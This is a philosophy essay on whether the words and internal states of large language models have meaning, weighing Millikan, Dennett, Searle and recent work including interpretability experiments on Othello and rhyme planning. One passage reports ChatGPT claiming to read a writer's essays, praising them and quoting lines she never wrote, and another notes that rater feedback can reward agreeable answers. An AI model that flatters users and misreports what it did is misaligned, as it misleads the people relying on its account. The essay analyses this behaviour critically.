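Millikan agrees with Dennett that what we think depends on natural selection, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about how definite it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she treats a representation as a message between something that produces it and something that uses it. For example, when a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors survive when there was danger, so the slap means there is danger at that place and time. It can mean this even if many slaps are false alarms, because slaps only had to be right often enough for the habit of diving to help beavers survive.

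By the same reasoning, the frog's signal means that there is food, because flicking out its tongue helped the frog's ancestors when it brought them food. A frog that swallows a lead pellet has therefore made a mistake. Neander disagrees because the frog's eye responds to things that are small, dark and moving but can't detect nutrition, and selection can't have favored the eye for an ability it never had. She concludes that the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there, so swallowing the pellet isn't an error. She still allows for some errors, such as when a frog with a certain kind of brain damage snaps at its own limbs.

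Two careful theories that start from natural selection therefore interpret the same frog differently. Dennett could take this as a sign that there is no fact about which is right. Millikan warns against concluding too quickly that there is no fact just because we can't discover it. We may never learn what some bone did for an extinct animal, but the bone's history may still have given it a definite function.

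She admits that some functions are indefinite. A peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting mates. If selection had pulled a nerve signal in two directions like this, the signal would be ambiguous between two meanings. She also grants that it's somewhat vague whether the frog's signal is about flies, nutrition or certain proteins. But she thinks these problems are local. Dennett took from Quine the idea that we can reinterpret one of a person's beliefs if we reinterpret others to compensate, which is how Brown and Jones can both do well with different accounts of Ella. Natural selection has no beliefs, so we can't reinterpret its purposes in this way.

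Millikan also reverses Dennett's order of explanation. Dennett thinks we understand what nature designed by taking the intentional stance toward it, while Millikan thinks the stance works on people only because natural selection designed them to be rational. Suppose the marks on the one visible corner of a sheet of paper match a few streets in Stockholm. You would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city only if you thought someone had drawn a map. In the same way, a few sensible actions are no reason to expect more unless something has shaped the creature to act sensibly.

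Her warning about evidence is a good answer to Dennett's claim that two well-supported interpretations leave no fact to find, but it doesn't deal with "glug", where no evidence is missing. She can still treat "glug" as one more local case, and nothing about it suggests that the tribe's thoughts about food or rain are equally unsettled. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says that after thirty years, theories of this kind still haven't dealt satisfactorily with indeterminacy. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, suggests that they might not have to eliminate it. Perhaps the frog's signal really has several candidate contents, and a theory that lists them all describes it correctly. The list would still be limited, because the signal might be about flies, food or dark moving specks but not about the moon.

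If Millikan is right, meanings can be fairly definite without being intrinsic, since they depend on history. They also needn't be derived in the way a map's meaning is, because nobody has to use or interpret the frog's signal for it to mean food. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, hold that nothing counts as thinking unless it involves "intrinsic, non-derived content". Millikan's theory could provide non-derived content that isn't intrinsic. It also doesn't reserve such content for living things, since she allows that learning, as well as natural selection, can coordinate a representation with its user.

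## Are the words and internal states of language models about anything?

Millikan's point about learning matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they get nearly all their abilities by learning from text. Schank's programmers wrote down what happens in restaurants, and rules for using that information, in symbols that meant something to them. Nobody writes such rules for a language model. The model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers called a vector. It adjusts each vector many times to reflect the surrounding tokens, then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in existing text, and a procedure slightly changes the numbers in the model to make the correct tokens more probable. To write,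 a chatbot picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers.

The vectors can reflect facts about meaning that nobody put in. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives a well-known example from an early system. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen", although the training text contained no labels for sex.

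Searle's argument doesn't depend on who wrote the rules, or on whether they deal with shapes or numbers. A rule book could list every number in a language model, and the man in the Chinese room could do the arithmetic by hand. Producing a single token might take him thousands of years, and he still wouldn't have learned any Chinese. The objections to the original argument apply here too, since something other than the man might understand Chinese.

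*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) reports that current models can pass the Turing test and many other behavioral tests associated with sophisticated human thinking. This success doesn't refute Searle, who granted that the man in the Chinese room could pass such a test, but for Dennett it is direct evidence of beliefs. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the disputes about these models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, and the dispute between Searle and Dennett certainly stems from such a disagreement.

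For Dennett, whether a system has beliefs and desires depends on how well attributing them predicts its behavior, so failed predictions count as well as successful ones. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It replied that it would read them as an editor would, praised them lavishly, and quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, say that it hadn't retrieved the essays. Anyone who took ChatGPT for an honest reader would have predicted its behavior badly, and would have done better to assume that it wanted to please her and hadn't read the essays. So the intentional stance may still work here if the beliefs and desires attributed to ChatGPT are less flattering.

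Other failures are harder to interpret. Van Duijn and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mancoridis and colleagues in which models correctly defined a concept, such as an ABAB rhyme scheme, and then misapplied it in ways that no person who could define it would. Dennett could say there is no definite answer to what such a model believes about rhyme. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) warn against concluding from poor performance that a model has no mind at all. People have minds, yet children make things up and wander off in the middle of conversations, and adults remember events that never happened.

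### Can words mean something if nobody meant them?

Whether a model's words have meaning is a separate question from whether the model has thoughts. A bank's computer can print a letter telling you that you owe fifty dollars. The letter is about you and your debt, but nobody supposes the computer has thoughts about either. The letter has derived intentionality because the computer's designers decided which sentence would go with which entry in the bank's records.

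Stone and Stojnić point out that this explanation doesn't apply to chatbots. No engineer decided that ChatGPT should refer to Guinzburg's essays as "those pieces", or chose those words to express particular information. If the words meant her essays, their meaning must have come from somewhere else.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that it didn't come from anywhere:

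1. What someone writes or says has a literal meaning only if she has certain intentions.
2. Language models don't have those intentions.
3. Therefore, their outputs have no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise by imagining that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she sees an animal, but everyone else can see that it's sports equipment and will take her to mean that. Even so, most people would say that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any set of marks could belong to countless possible languages, and something has to determine which one a speaker is using. On their view, it is enough that a thought about the animal leads Sita to say the sentence; she doesn't have to think about language.

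They defend the second premise by arguing that training teaches a model only which tokens tend to occur together. The same kind of network can learn from images, proteins or brain scans, and they see no way for the network to detect that its vectors represent language. If it has anything like an intention, it is to predict a token.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that chatbots' outputs are meaningless, so they have to explain why chatbots are so useful. They say that we pretend a competent speaker produced the text, and so give it an "ersatz" meaning. Suppose you ask whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that a bat can. On their view, there is no fact about whether "bat" in this answer means the animal or the sports equipment, and we choose the animal because that interpretation is more likely to teach us something.

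This is hard to believe, and one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for it is weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about animals or sports. That is true of the vector a token starts with, but the model then adjusts it to fit the surrounding text. Grindrod explains that older systems couldn't distinguish a river bank from a bank that lends money, and that current ones were designed to do so. When the chatbot answers the question about mammals, its internal state for "bat" differs from the one it would have in a conversation about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the difference only reflects which words appear together, but they can no longer say that nothing in the model favors one meaning over the other.

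### Testing the premise about intentions

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) base their answer on externalism. They imagine a student named Luke who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, the false claim that he proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though what he believes about Peano fits Gödel better. The name in his message refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the name would refer to no one, because the ants belong to no such community.

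Language models are trained on text whose words have histories of use. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's lack of contact with the world is no reason to deny that its words refer to things. They don't claim to have proved that the words refer, because it is unclear whether a model belongs to a community of speakers.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a word's history isn't enough to give it reference unless the speaker intends to use the word as others do. Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, imagined hearing the name "Napoleon" and giving it to a pet aardvark. The new use is causally connected to the emperor but doesn't refer to him, because the owner doesn't intend to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that speakers may need some intention of this kind, but think it must be very slight, since small children use names successfully. They leave open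 whether a model could have it.

Mandelkern and Linzen also describe Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only by text on a screen. We would presumably say he could refer to Peano. The example supports their point about contact with the world. But Izzy is a person with intentions, so it doesn't show that a speaker can refer without them.

Slips of the tongue are a better test, such as Stone and Stojnić's example of a speaker who means to say "tennis racket" but says "tennis bat". She has used the word "bat" even though she intended to use another. In another of their examples, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse gives a patient a test at four, she can fairly say that she followed the doctor's instructions. It would be very odd to say that the message had only seemed to mean something.

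Hattiangadi and Schoubye could point out that both speakers intended something. The slip and the misdirected message show that words can have a meaning that doesn't match the speaker's intention, not that they can have one without any intention. But someone who mumbles "the train is late" in her sleep probably intends nothing, and she has still produced an English sentence.

Stone and Stojnić think reference depends on which word the speaker's language system selected, and on whether that word goes back through other speakers to the people who first used it. This explains the slip, because the speaker's brain selected "bat". It also seems to explain Sita's remark without appealing to her intention, since her brain presumably selected the word for the animal. A language model could meet the same condition if training had organized its input into separate words, including ones that look alike.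 Its different states for the two kinds of bat are some evidence that this happens.

Externalists still need a rule for deciding what a model's words refer to. In an earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever suggested that a name refers to the main source of the information that a system learned to associate with it in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. Under this rule, if most of the training text with that name is about a famous boxer, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This objection is a good one, and the rule needs to take account of the current conversation as well as the training text.

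Grindrod uses Millikan's theory to explain meaning without appealing to intentions. On that theory, people keep using a word or a form of sentence because it is useful to both speakers and hearers. People keep making statements, for example, partly because statements often give hearers true beliefs. A particular sentence counts as a statement because of how it was copied from earlier ones, regardless of what its producer has in mind. Grindrod argues that a language model learns from a record of people using words for such purposes, so those purposes help explain why it produces a word where it does. They don't help explain the marks left by the ants, which match a sentence by coincidence.

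Grindrod doubts that the words of a much simpler program, such as one that chooses each word by looking only at the word before it, would qualify. This distinction is hard to defend, since people's purposes also affect which words tend to follow which, and so affect what the simple program produces. It seems more natural to say that the simple program produces real words but rarely combines them into a sensible sentence.

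Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer another argument that models aren't sensitive to meaning. Suppose people wrote the same sentences they do now but meant different things by them. A model trained on those sentences would have the same parameters and give the same outputs. This shows that nothing inside the model is enough by itself to determine what its words mean. But externalists already say this about people. The twins in Putnam's thought experiment are exactly alike inside, yet they mean different liquids by "water".

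The words a chatbot produces probably mean what they ordinarily mean in English. Searle's view allows for this, since he accepted that the symbols in the Chinese room got their meanings from Chinese speakers. Grindrod likewise describes models as dependent on human speakers. Many of us can talk about Aristotle only because other people once met him, and models rely on other people in this way for everything they write about. Stone and Stojnić say that their argument doesn't require a chatbot to have a mind.

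### Does a model have thoughts of its own?

Cappelen and Dever go much further, holding that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with beliefs, desires and knowledge. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understood a question and answered it, and infer what else must be true of something that can do this.

People also made such observations about ELIZA, a chatbot that Weizenbaum built in the 1960s. It imitated a therapist by turning people's sentences into questions, and they felt it sympathized with them. Cappelen and Dever reply that this impression soon disappears with ELIZA but persists with current models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, object that better performance might just make the illusion stronger. This objection is obviously right on Searle's view. Dennett holds that an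 interpretation that keeps making good predictions in new situations isn't an illusion, though a user's feeling of being understood is not the same as a good prediction.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues on Searle's side that models have only derived intentionality. He compares a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that reads 22°C. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken. If the room is colder than 22°C, the thermometer is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake about anything, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks that models are like the thermometer, for three reasons:

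- Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, not for telling the truth.
- A model that learns only from text connects tokens with other tokens and not with things. Keshet thinks that models that also process images still rely mainly on text.
- A model picks its words at random from a range of likely ones, and a random pick is not a choice.

Keshet uses this conclusion to argue that models can't be morally responsible for what they do, but the argument about intentionality can be judged separately.

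He is right that randomness isn't choice, but engineers can set a model to take the most probable token every time, so randomness can't be what prevents it from having thoughts. His point about training would also count against human thought. Natural selection favored our ancestors only for surviving and having offspring, not for having true beliefs as such, yet people have thoughts about predators and food. So a process can produce a state that is about something even if that isn't what it selects for.

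Cappelen and Dever describe a more general mistake, which is to infer from "this is a text predictor" that "this is just a text predictor". A hundred-dollar bill consists of dyed linen and cotton, but that doesn't make it worthless. If this kind of description showed that a machine had no thoughts, then describing the brain as just a network of electrical signals would show that we had none either. Keshet can reply that human thoughts have meaning *for* the person who has them. That may be the real difference, but then the details of how language models work do little to support his conclusion. He would need to show that nothing could have meaning for a model, which is close to showing that it couldn't be conscious.

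Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, also applies one standard to brains and machines. He says that what makes a mind human is a combination of simpler properties, none of which is distinctively human, and that nothing prevents machines from having these properties. We readily say that a forklift lifts a box, even though only people and animals used to lift things. He argues that most thinking and understanding doesn't depend on having experiences, and he doesn't claim that models have them.

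If this is correct, human thoughts have no extra ingredient that a model could lack, much as Dennett held. But the forklift is a convenient example, because lifting a box requires only that the box go up. Searle would say that a thought must be about something as well as have the right effects, and Masley's comparison doesn't show that the effects are enough.

In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) attacks Searle's premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics. A finite rule book can't list the answer to every possible sum, so if the Chinese room can do any sum, its book must contain a general method. Choi says that a system knows a subject if a description of fixed length lets it produce an unlimited number of independent correct answers, and that it merely memorizes if the description has to grow with the number of answers. He argues that wherever we can specify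 which answers are correct, meaning is just the right arrangement of procedures.

This gives Dennett a principled reason to exclude Block's machine, which looks up its replies in an enormous list of conversations. It is less effective against Searle. The two rules for adding rows of strokes also give an unlimited number of correct sums, so they would count as knowing addition, but neither rule specifies that the strokes stand for numbers. Searle and Dennett disagree about the origin of intentionality, which Choi leaves for separate treatment.

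### Changing a model's mind from the inside

Researchers can now look for evidence in a model's internal states as well as its answers. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish between finding information in those states and showing that the model uses it. Their best example is Othello, a board game in which players place black and white pieces on 64 squares and turn over each other's pieces.

In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a second program, called a probe, which could recover the position of every piece from the model's internal numbers. This probe was fairly complex, so it may have worked out the position itself rather than reading it from the model. Nanda and colleagues later found that a much simpler probe could also recover the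 board, as long as it classified the pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

The researchers next changed the model's internal numbers to match a board with one piece turned over. The model began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board, not the real one. This is good evidence that the internal state affects the model's predictions and isn't just a by-product that happens to match the board.

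More recent experiments have applied the same method to language. In 2024 Zhu and colleagues gave two models stories in which a character has a false belief. In a standard example, someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is out. The researchers could read what the character believed and what was true separately from the models' internal states. Changing these states altered the models' answers, even on tasks that the researchers hadn't used to find the states.

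In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a publicly available chatbot, writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its internal states already represented words that could complete the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the planned word or substituted another, the model wrote a different second line. Because the planned word was part of the text the model was about to write, and not something outside it, the result is better evidence of planning than of a connection with the world.

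A system can predict well without a good internal model. Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi rides in Manhattan, and it predicted the next turn almost perfectly. But it did badly when they introduced unusual detours, and the street map they reconstructed from its predictions was full of impossible streets. They also found that a model trained on random games of Othello had a more coherent internal model of the board than one trained on championship games, probably because the random games covered more of the possible positions.

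#### What Searle could say

Searle could accept all of these results and still deny that any of these states is about anything. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room cools, and bending it by hand turns on the heating, but Searle still thinks thermostats have no beliefs. He could also say that the Othello model's state is about a board only because researchers interpret it that way.

The thermostat is a fair comparison, but the claim about interpretation is weaker. The simple probe failed when researchers labelled the pieces "black" and "white" but worked when they labelled them "mine" and "yours". They had to discover which labels fitted, so not just any interpretation would do. Searle can reply, as he did about computation, that they discovered a pattern rather than a meaning.

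#### What Dennett could say

On Dennett's view, the state is a real pattern because anyone who knows the position on the board can predict, without following all the model's arithmetic, which moves it will treat as legal. Dennett never required beliefs to match separate structures inside a system, so he could welcome the discovery, but his view doesn't depend on it. The discovery would matter more to Fodor, who did require such a match.

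Dennett wouldn't have to attribute many beliefs or desires to the Othello model. Its training rewarded legal moves, not good ones, so we can't predict what it will do by assuming that it wants to win. Bennett might say that it has no beliefs at all. The intentional stance is far more useful for a chatbot that answers questions about Maxi, plans a rhyme and changes its plan when something interferes.

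#### What Millikan could say

On Millikan's theory, what a state represents depends on what it was selected to do. In the Othello model, one part of the network produces a state, and a later part uses it to predict a move. Training kept this arrangement because it led to correct predictions when the state matched the position on the board. On her theory, that is a good reason to say that the state represents the position. The theory also explains what goes wrong when researchers alter the state. The later part still works properly, but the state it uses is now false.

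This is harder to apply to a chatbot. Grindrod thinks that a model's words have meaning on Millikan's theory, but denies that predicting text gives the model thoughts about the world. A model could learn to predict sentences in a meaningless invented language. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that later training on people's ratings can connect the model to the world, if raters reward answers for being true. Grindrod finds it odd that such a small part of the training should make the difference, when most of a model's abilities come from predicting text.

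The amount of training doesn't seem important, since even brief learning could give a state a new function. What the ratings reward matters more. Stone and Stojnić report that people often prefer an answer that supports their mistakes to one that corrects them. If so, training might have selected a state because it matched the facts or because it matched what a rater wanted to hear, a problem similar to the one raised by the frog's signal.

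Some feedback doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, a model that writes and runs a program gets feedback on whether the program fails, and a model that deletes a file can no longer open it. If engineers use these results for further training, they select the model's internal states partly by what happened to the program or file. Millikan would then have a much better reason to say that those states are about programs and files, even if the results reached the model only as text.
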